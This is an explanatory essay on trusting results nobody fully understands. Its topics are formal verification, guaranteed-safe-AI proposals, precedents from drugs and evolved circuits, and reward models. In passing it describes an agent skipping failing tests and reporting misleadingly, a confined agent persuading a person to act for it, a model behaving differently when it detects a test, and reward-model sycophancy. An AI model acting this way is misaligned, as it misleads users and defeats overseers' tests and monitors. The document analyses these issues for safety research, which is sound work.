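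The main gain is that people can build on results they have not checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck", in which mathematicians cannot verify everything, so they rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Who wrote a proof matters much less when the proof is formal. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's result immediately removes that assumption from those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions, the relatives of the zeta function that his proof covers. One of these theorems guarantees that Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers never gives a wrong answer. A programmer can rely on that guarantee without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

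However, formal checking doesn't show whether a result matters. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35. Terence Tao divides mathematical work into producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and adding it to theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't complete the others on their own. He says a machine's proof can lack a "penumbra" of further insight. People who look for a proof themselves learn which approaches fail and which steps matter, and some of this knowledge ends up in what they write.

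Some mathematicians have found AI papers hard to read. Radziwiłł called OpenAI's papers on the weaker Riemann result horribly written, and Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on one of Claude's papers after two hours because it was too complicated. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks an AI for a paper's new ideas and overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself instead of reading the paper directly.

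Mathematicians agree less about how serious the loss is. According to IBTimes Australia, James Maynard said he was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced it. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng does not count it as mathematics at all, and compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter. Thurston would probably have sympathised, since he thought the purpose of proofs was to help people understand mathematics.

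Mathematicians also lose something practical when no one can follow a proof, since they value new proofs partly for techniques they can use on other problems. Axiom announced on November 29 that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and that it assumes three published theorems as extra axioms. Someone who understands those theorems still has to confirm that Axiom stated them correctly.

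## Could a machine-checked proof replace understanding of an alignment method?

Number theorists could accept the Riemann hypothesis so quickly because they had only one line to read, and a kernel checked the other 17 million. Some AI safety researchers hope to treat alignment the same way. People would write or review a specification that states precisely what an AI system must do. An AI would supply the system and a formal proof that it meets the specification, and a small program would check the proof. People would need to understand the claim and its assumptions (grade 1). The program would handle grade 3, and nobody would need to know why the system works.

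Machine-checked proof works well for software that keeps an agent off the open internet. The specification could be that the program forwards a message only if its destination is on an approved list. The older internet addressing scheme, IPv4, allows about 280 trillion combinations of address and port number. A proof covers all of them, whereas a tester can try only a tiny share, and several tests may all miss the same mistake. If the proof passes, any remaining mistake must be in the specification, the checker or the proof's assumptions about the computer.

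### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known version of the plan comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to carry a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For the internet guard, it would cover the operating system, the network hardware and what an attacker can do.
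- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A level 9 verifier gives a limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the world model. Level 10 also requires that people can read, understand and check the proof. A footnote exempts formal proofs from this requirement, because people "need not understand the system or proof", only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. Dalrymple and colleagues would still ideally like people to understand the world model, since the guarantee depends on it.

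The guarantee also gets weaker if the world model might be wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand and the system takes 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million. Agents that take thousands of actions a day therefore need a very accurate world model, or a specification that depends on very little of the world.

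### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. In April 2025 it funded nine teams to try the approach in particular industries. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes one team's work on coordinating millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, where operators had been unwilling to use learned controllers without safety guarantees.

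The programme has changed a lot since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to build specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain the necessary skills anyway. His successor as director, Ammann, published a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and described international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

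ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason, rather than any difficulty with modelling the physical world. Still, the programme has moved towards software, where a world model is easiest to write because it is mostly a description of a computer. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will then have to understand and audit.

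### Software that comes with a proof

People wrote verified software long before AI could. The seL4 microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what each program may access. In 2009, its developers published a proof that its code meets its specification. CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, comes with a proof that the translation preserves what the source code does. Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by testers in an American defence programme, including on a manned helicopter.

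These proofs took a lot of work. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, probably meaning person-years. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

AI has sharply reduced the effort needed to produce machine-checked proofs. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified the core cryptographic code of Signal, the messaging app, in four weeks. Its agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect that reasoning to the compiled code, so people do not have to trust the compiler. The team also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system proved both versions insecure. Two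 bugs are a small sample, but this is a sensible way to test a specification, because a specification that a broken program can satisfy is useless.

DeepMind's proof for Signal's code still required a lot of human work. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people must trust. At a minute a line, one person would need about eleven working weeks to read them. Human experts reviewed every specification. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic functions are sound, and it doesn't cover the rest of the app. DeepMind had earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation to build on, and it has not disclosed the cost. In Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri warns against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to letting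 it take an exam it wrote itself.

Signal is one of several such cases. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists verified code in Amazon's data services and, since July 2026, in Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt. In all these cases, engineers could state exactly what they wanted from the code.

### Trying to specify honesty

An automated alignment researcher might deliver a model together with a proof that the model does not deceive its user. To write such a proof, someone must first define deception formally. For example, a coding agent might run 38 of 40 tests, skip the two it expects to fail, and report, "All the tests I ran passed." This is true but misleading, so a definition that covers only false statements would miss it.

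A first attempt at a specification requires every statement in the model's reply to be true. The agent's report satisfies this, although it is plainly misleading, while a model that gives the wrong year for a battle by honest mistake violates it. The specification also requires a complete record of what is true, which nobody has.

We could instead require the model to assert only what it believes. If B(c) is the probability that the model itself gives to a claim c, the condition is

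B(c) > ½ for every claim c in the reply

This excuses the honest mistake, but the agent's report still passes. The condition also assumes that people can determine B from the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verifying such a condition requires a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs, which is difficult for a black box. Researchers could train a small classifier to estimate B from the model's internal activity, but the proof would then be about the classifier's output, which may differ from what the model believes.

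The agent's report is misleading because of its effect on the user, so a better specification might concern that effect. Let P(c) be the user's confidence in a claim before the reply, and P(c | r) their confidence after reading the reply r. The condition is

P(c | r) ≤ P(c) for every claim c that the model believes is false

This condition catches the skipped tests, because the report makes the user more confident that the code works. But it also forbids the model from bluffing in a poker game the user asked it to play. If the user is already certain that the code works, the condition allows the model to leave out a failure, because the omission doesn't raise their confidence. The verifier would also need a mathematical model of what people come to believe when they read a text.

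Deception usually involves intention, so we might try to specify that too. A model deceives if it chooses a reply because the reply will create a false belief, and would have chosen differently otherwise. This definition is closer to what people mean by the word. But to prove that a network never deceives in this sense, we would need an account of how it chooses its replies, which is the grade 4 understanding that the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

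A laboratory could avoid defining deception by training a classifier on examples of it and requiring that the classifier never flag a reply. Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of specifications includes this kind, in which the top level is written in formal logic and neural networks supply the human concepts. The proof would be exact, but nobody could read the specification, because its central term would be a neural network. Any deceptive reply that the classifier missed would be a loophole, and an AI searching for a system that passes might well find one.

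A narrower specification does much better. Let F be the set of failures in the task log and R the set of failures that the report lists. Require that

R = F

An agent that lists everything that could have gone wrong fails this condition, and so does one that omits a logged failure. A few lines of ordinary code can meet the condition by copying the failures from the log into the report, and people can verify those lines without proving anything about the neural network. The condition does not cover tests that never ran, so the two skipped tests can go unreported unless the log must account for every test. The agent could also meet the condition and still add a sentence dismissing a real failure as a glitch. The condition does not apply to conversations that have no log.

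Privacy shows that an exact definition of part of a vague idea can still be valuable. Under differential privacy, the result of an analysis must be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that set how much the result may depend on one person. The definition does not cover everything people call privacy, but people can use it to settle arguments. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that examined an algorithm published with a privacy guarantee of this kind. The agent found a flaw in the proof using a counterexample with three items, and a test of the code confirmed that the guarantee failed. The agent's own proofs are in ordinary language, so people still have to review them.

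Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most alignment methods share the difficulty of writing specifications, since they too have to define what they are optimising for. They also expect AI to help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different answers. That would have helped with the skipped tests and the poker game, which are cases of this kind. But people would still have to decide which answer is right in each case.

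### The model and the world

Even with a good specification, a proof only guarantees something about the world model, which may differ from the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. An agent behind a perfectly verified internet guard might also persuade an employee to send a message for it. The proof would remain valid, because it only covers connections that the program makes.

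Critics think this gap rules out strong guarantees against the most serious dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that DNA synthesis machines could come with a proof that they cannot make certain pathogens. This is an ordinary software problem for a fixed list of known sequences, but deciding whether a new sequence could harm people would require predicting its effects on the human body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Critics add that nobody could measure a human body in enough detail to run a model that predicts these effects. A proof about a machine's design would also not show that a particular machine matches the design, a problem that Ammann lists as unsolved.

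Critics argued in 2024 that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. This prediction fits what happened with Signal, where agents wrote millions of lines of proof while experts still reviewed every specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. A world model can include uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Any approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible.

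The last reply is weaker than it seems. An AI needs to predict only that one plan will work, and it can avoid situations it does not understand, but a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, including side effects. The AI's knowledge might also exist only inside a neural network, where people can't audit it. The second reply is stronger. A team that must write down "the agent cannot influence employees" is more likely to notice that this is false than a team that never states it.

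The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. But the bounds for drugs come from trials on patients, so the comparison supports careful measurement at least as much as proof. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself.

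### Why proofs about neural networks are expensive

Some exact specifications are still very hard to prove for a neural network. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. This is impossible in practice for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, which can receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 pieces. A shorter proof must use some fact about the network that covers many inputs at once.

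In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how much such facts help. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that a network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whichever number gets the most attention.

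The researchers used this knowledge to write 102 kinds of proof, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. If a proof does not explain part of the network, it must assume that this part behaves in the worst possible way. These are four of the proofs, with averages over the 151 networks:

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the inside of the network | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
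| The network's division into three pathways, and which parts matter | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The fuller account of how it finds the largest number | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the fact that some parts barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to both require and provide more understanding of the network. They also found that guarantees were tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely, even among proofs of similar length. These are correlations on one toy task, and the researchers chose which proofs to try.

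The main obstacle was noise. Each part of a network has small, unexplained effects that mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof cannot assume that they cancel unless someone knows why. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that this noise often has no short explanation that people could understand. The problem could be much worse in a deeper network. If the worst-case error doubled at each layer, it would grow about a billionfold over 30 layers.

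A proof about a neural network may therefore require the understanding it was meant to replace, but people don't have to be the ones who have that understanding. People studied the networks in this experiment, but an AI could do the same and write its findings into a proof, leaving people with a valid guarantee that they can't explain. A short proof may also teach its readers little. Gross and colleagues say that theirs led to no qualitatively new insights.

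Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this use, and two later papers have developed it. A program takes a network and an explanation of it, and returns the accuracy that the explanation can guarantee. If an automated researcher writes a persuasive account of its training method that leaves out most of what the network does, the guarantee will be weak. This would work only for networks small enough for the calculation and for properties that people have already specified.

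Some proofs avoid the need to explain the whole network. For a neural controller on a power grid, an AI can search for a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives every state of the grid a number that falls at each step until the grid settles. A checker confirms that the number always falls, and nobody needs to know how the controller makes its decisions. Another approach replaces the network. *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that extracts the method a small network learned for adding numbers, rewrites it as ordinary code, and proves that the code adds any numbers correctly. Both approaches need something exact to check against, either a mathematical model of the grid or the definition of addition, so neither helps with honesty until someone can define it.

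### What people can specify today

Most alignment solutions combine parts that people can already specify with parts that they cannot.

| Part of the solution | What people can specify today | What they cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that confines an agent | Connections go only to approved addresses | The agent cannot get a person to act for it |
| Training method | The code computes the stated loss, and no test question is in the training data | The trained model will be honest in new situations |
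| Evaluation | The scoring program follows its written rule, and the agent cannot change its own score | A good score means that the model does not deceive |
| Monitor | Every action waits for the monitor's approval, and the agent cannot switch it off | The monitor recognises sabotage |
| Safety argument | The conclusion follows from the premises | The premises are true |

Attempting a machine-checked proof can be useful for finding some errors. For the invented reporting method, an attempt to prove that the training data and the test do not overlap would have failed at once and exposed the leaked test tasks. It would not have found the swapped labels, because someone has to judge which report is accurate.

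A proof can also reduce what people need to understand. If it shows that every action must pass through the monitor, people can spend less effort on the agent and more on whether the monitor recognises sabotage. But the monitor is usually a neural network too, so they will have to judge that from tests and whatever they can learn about how it works.

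## When have medicine and engineering relied on things no one understood?

Nobody can yet define honesty precisely enough to prove that a model has it, so people have to judge most alignment methods by trying them out. Doctors have judged drugs this way for centuries, and some engineers now do the same with software-designed parts.

### Aspirin and thalidomide

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors knew how to use it to relieve pain and fever (grade 2), but nobody knew why it worked (grade 4) until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins. These substances promote pain, fever and inflammation, but they also protect the stomach lining, so Vane's finding also explained why aspirin could cause stomach bleeding. Researchers later found that aspirin permanently disables the enzyme involved. Blood platelets can't make more of that enzyme, so a small daily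 dose is enough to reduce clotting.

Doctors had used aspirin for decades before American studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Vane's explanation of how aspirin works had not predicted the link.

Thalidomide had a much shorter record. The German company Chemie Grünenthal released it in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, when it came off the market. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* recounts that routine tests on rodents had found it non-toxic. But it damaged unborn children, leaving many with severely shortened arms and legs. Estimates put the number affected at more than 10,000.

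More testing of the same kind might not have helped. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* quotes a review of tests after the disaster on about 10 strains of rats, 15 strains of mice, 11 breeds of rabbits and many other animals. The drug caused birth defects in these animals only occasionally. Monkeys proved much more sensitive, so a trial on pregnant monkeys would probably have caught the harm, but no regulator required one.

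Requiring an explanation of how a drug works would have kept thalidomide off the market, along with aspirin and many other useful drugs of the time. It would also have delayed thalidomide's return by about twelve years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with compulsory pregnancy tests and contraception, but researchers did not identify the protein through which it causes birth defects until 2010. The FDA could keep the drug away from the patients it would harm because it knew who they were.

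Trials also have a statistical limit. If n patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, then with 95% confidence the true rate of that harm is below about

3 ÷ n

A trial of 3,000 patients can rule out a harm that affects more than about 1 in 1,000, but only for people like those in the trial. If none of the 3,000 was pregnant, the trial can't rule out harms during pregnancy.

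### London's argument for accuracy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used cases like aspirin to argue against the view that doctors should not act on a machine learning system's advice unless the system can explain it. He pointed out that doctors often make decisions they can't fully explain, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. He argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete and often wrong, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and checking that it is accurate. He would have regulators require evidence that each system is accurate and limit it to the uses that evidence covers.

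Explanations have misled doctors. In the 1980s, they often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. Most cardiologists would have said they understood the treatment. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which compared two of them with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, versus 26 of 743 on the placebo.

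One reply to London is that people may not have to choose between accuracy and understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in the same year that for many high-stakes decisions, a model simple enough to read can be about as accurate as an opaque one. Her argument is most convincing for models that use tables of patient data, and nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

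Another reply is that a model can be accurate on past data and still be unsafe to use. In the 1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the data had died less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the team rejected the neural network, the most accurate model, because it might have learned similar things that nobody could see.

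London could answer that the models had proved accurate only at predicting deaths under existing care, and that his standard would require a separate trial before using them to decide who can safely go home. That is a good answer, but some asthma patients might have died in the trial, whereas reading the learned rule revealed the mistake before anyone was hurt.

### Circuits that no one designed

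Engineers usually know why their products work, because they have designed each part for a purpose. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that was evolved by a computer program instead. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using no clock and only 100 cells of a chip whose wiring a computer can change. The program tested 50 random configurations on the real chip, then repeatedly combined and altered the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit seemed to work perfectly.

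Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding each one's output constant in turn, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects, which designers normally try to prevent.

The circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved and began to make mistakes outside it. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to recover. He expected trouble on other chips of the same type, although he did not try any in this paper. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages. Someone who knew the conditions in which the circuit had evolved could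 have predicted these weaknesses without understanding how it worked.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has had more practical success with wireless chips. In December 2024, the group published designs that AI had produced in hours instead of weeks, and Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that they were more efficient than existing ones. The AI designs the metal structures that carry and filter signals. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) explains that a neural network quickly predicts how each candidate shape will behave, so the software can search through many of them. Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

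These chips are easier to trust than Thompson's circuit because engineers know the physics of metal structures very well. They can accurately simulate any shape, however odd, and then measure the finished chip. But they have no way to tell why a particular shape works, so they struggle when one doesn't.

In a later study from the group, *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) tried using AI to fill this gap. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 seven designs that had missed their specifications, each a grid of metal tiles that looks rather like a QR code. For each design, the model could change up to twelve tiles and request five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one case, it identified a patch of metal connected only to ground and moved two tiles to connect it to the signal path instead. It predicted that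 the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

This is a small study. Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair once and did not check how well random changes would do with the same number of simulations. But the model's explanations refer to ordinary circuit components, so an engineer can check them.

### How aviation certifies software

Aviation requires much more understanding than medicine does. Airliner software generally has to meet a standard called DO-178. Engineers write down what the software must do, break this into smaller requirements, and write code to meet them. They must trace each piece of code back to a requirement, so that somebody can say what each part is for. They must also test every requirement, including what happens when a sensor fails or sends nonsensical data. For the most critical software, they have to show that the tests exercise every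 decision in the code.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. The program that runs the network is short, because it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. A single photograph exercises nearly all of it, so tests could cover almost all the code and still reveal very little about whether the network can find a runway in fog. Engineers also can't divide "find the runway" into a requirement for each of the network's millions of weights. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the inadequacy of DO-178 and similar standards to this shift from writing requirements to training on data. A joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, noted that the current approach assumes people design software so that other people can explain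 and audit it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules to fill the gap. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not be able to describe a learned component's behaviour fully, and it asks for other evidence. Developers have to show that their data are representative, declare the conditions in which the component may operate, test it in abnormal conditions, and watch for declining performance in service. For the runway finder, the declared conditions might be daylight, five kilometres of visibility and a paved runway with standard markings. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system.

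Developers can also pair the learned part with conventional software. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) describes safety monitors, built with traditional techniques, that limit what the whole system can do. A monitor for the runway finder could compare its answer with the aircraft's satellite position and hand control to the pilot if the two disagree. Engineers would certify the monitor in the usual way, without needing to know how the network recognises runways.

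EASA treats developers' tools similarly. A tool may not need approval if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on that output without such checks. An automated alignment researcher is a tool in this sense, and people can rarely verify the training methods it produces fully.

These rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. By September 2026 it had not answered the comments on it, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and had not published a second proposal for particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft covering systems that are more autonomous and may operate with no person present.

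### Does alignment meet the same conditions?

In these cases, five conditions made it reasonable to rely on something that nobody could explain. Each has also failed at some point.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many independent trials | Aspirin, with millions of patients | Thompson's circuit, which evolved on one corner of one chip |
| Bounded use | Thalidomide since 1998 | Thalidomide in the 1950s, when pregnant women took it without any trial in pregnancy |
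| Visible and reversible failures | A wireless chip that fails on the test bench | Birth defects from thalidomide |
| Monitoring after release | Learned aircraft components, under EASA's proposals | Aspirin, whose link to Reye's syndrome took about 80 years to emerge |
| No opponent | Any drug | Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests |

Alignment methods have had few independent trials. A drug trial includes thousands of patients who differ from one another. For a training method, the closest equivalent to a patient is a whole trained model, and researchers have tried each of the AI-found methods on only a handful. Developers can test a single model much more thoroughly. If it behaves well in 30,000 varied conversations, then by the formula above, its failure rate in such conversations is below about 1 in 10,000. A model that has a million conversations a day could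 still fail in 100 of them.

Developers can define the range of uses for some systems but not others. They could write down the operating domain of a model that only sorts messages into categories, as EASA asks. A general assistant has to handle whatever its users bring to it, and a training method that works on one kind of task may do much worse on another, as Anthropic's agents found with code.

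Thalidomide shows why it matters whether a failure is visible. Almost 90% of the children it injured in Germany had malformed limbs, according to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*. Such defects were otherwise so rare that two doctors, working independently, connected them with the drug. Nobody knows how many miscarriages it caused, because miscarriages are common and doctors could not tell which ones were due to the drug. Users notice a chatbot's flattery, as doctors noticed the limb defects. Deception is more like the miscarriages, because a false statement that users believe looks to them like a true one.

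Some of thalidomide's effects were reversible. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had numb feet and hands after taking the drug for months. The numbness subsided when they stopped taking it. *Thalidomide-Revisited* notes that this nerve damage concerned the FDA, which had not approved the drug, so a visible and reversible harm helped protect American children from a permanent one. Minor failures in AI models can serve as warnings in the same way, but only if milder, related failures appear before the serious ones.

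Alignment has an advantage in monitoring. A company that runs its own model can record every conversation, while no drug maker could monitor its patients that closely. However, once a company has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or recall the copies. Even when a company runs the model itself, people can't read all the records, so other AI models usually do much of the reading.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A drug acts the same way in a trial as in normal use, but Volkswagen's cars had software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They passed every official test, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed it in 2014 by measuring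 exhaust during ordinary driving.

A language model can also behave differently in a test, even if nobody intended it to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during evaluations that it seemed to be taking a test. Developers can make tests more like ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did by driving on normal roads. But a capable model may pick up clues its testers missed, and good results are weak evidence about a model that can tell when it is being tested.

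The comparison with medicine therefore works best for narrow systems whose mistakes people can see. Suppose a laboratory uses an opaque classifier to find flattering answers in its training data. Reviewers can check a random 500 of its decisions, measure its error rate and replace it if necessary. The classifier cannot predict which decisions they will check. Laboratories already use reward models and safety classifiers partly on this basis, although a classifier that blocks dangerous requests must also withstand people who search for its mistakes.

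The comparison with medicine and engineering fails for a system that may behave well only under observation, and for any failure that people cannot undo. London's rule requires a trial of each new use, but a trial that could reveal an irreversible failure might also cause it. The pneumonia project is a better precedent because its researchers found the error by reading a rule before any hospital had acted on it.

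## Which parts of alignment already rely on models no one understands?

To turn a base model into a public assistant, AI laboratories already rely on several components that nobody can explain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes two ways of reinforcing good answers once the model has learned from examples. Developers can reward either answers that people prefer or correct solutions to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Anyone can read a program that compares an answer with the right one, but no such program exists for preferences, so developers train another model to predict which answers people prefer. They then use more models to filter and test the result.

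| Component | Its job | What people know about it | What they don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | Scores answers during training | The training data, the loss function and the accuracy on preference tests | Why a particular answer gets its score |
| AI judge | Applies written principles to answers | The principles, and how often the judge agrees with experts | How it will apply a principle to an unusual answer |
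| Safety classifier | Blocks dangerous requests and replies | The written policy, and how often it blocks harmless messages | Which disguises will get past it |
| AI auditor | Tries to provoke bad behaviour before release | Its instructions, and how many planted faults it finds | Which faults its scenarios miss |
| Trained model | Answers the public | The recipe and the test scores | How it will behave in a new kind of situation |

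For most of these components, people know the recipe (grade 2) and can check some of the data (part of grade 3), but they know very little about why the components work (grade 4).

### How a reward model works

To collect preference data, developers get two answers to a prompt, usually from language models, and ask a person which is better. For a question about sleeping badly, one answer might be a single sensible sentence and the other a page of headings and bullet points. The developers store the prompt with both answers and the person's choice.

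They then take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal activity at the end of an answer into one number, the score r. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives the standard formula for turning two scores into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model's predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability it gives to the raters' actual choices. The loss on each comparison is −log P(winner), which is 0.31 here if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

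Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Developers therefore can't tell from a score of 2 alone whether an answer is true or safe. The score only means that raters would probably choose that answer over one that scores 1.

The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write it, is

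new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose the assistant used to give two answers equally often, and one of them scores 0.3 higher only because it sounds more confident. With β = 1, the assistant will now give that answer 57% of the time, which hardly matters. With β = 10, it will give it 95% of the time.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score for those answers rose at first and then fell. Lambert still describes the reward signal as a proxy at best.

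### What reward models get wrong

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models, including the one at the top of a public leaderboard. To measure sycophancy, they took only the questions on which a model scored the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The 63% came from an older model, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

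The reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained on such scores will learn to sound certain. An older reward model favoured long answers. Developers of newer ones tried to correct for this, and several of their models now penalise long answers even when they are right. All these tests used questions with definite answers, so they don't measure how large the biases are on open-ended ones.

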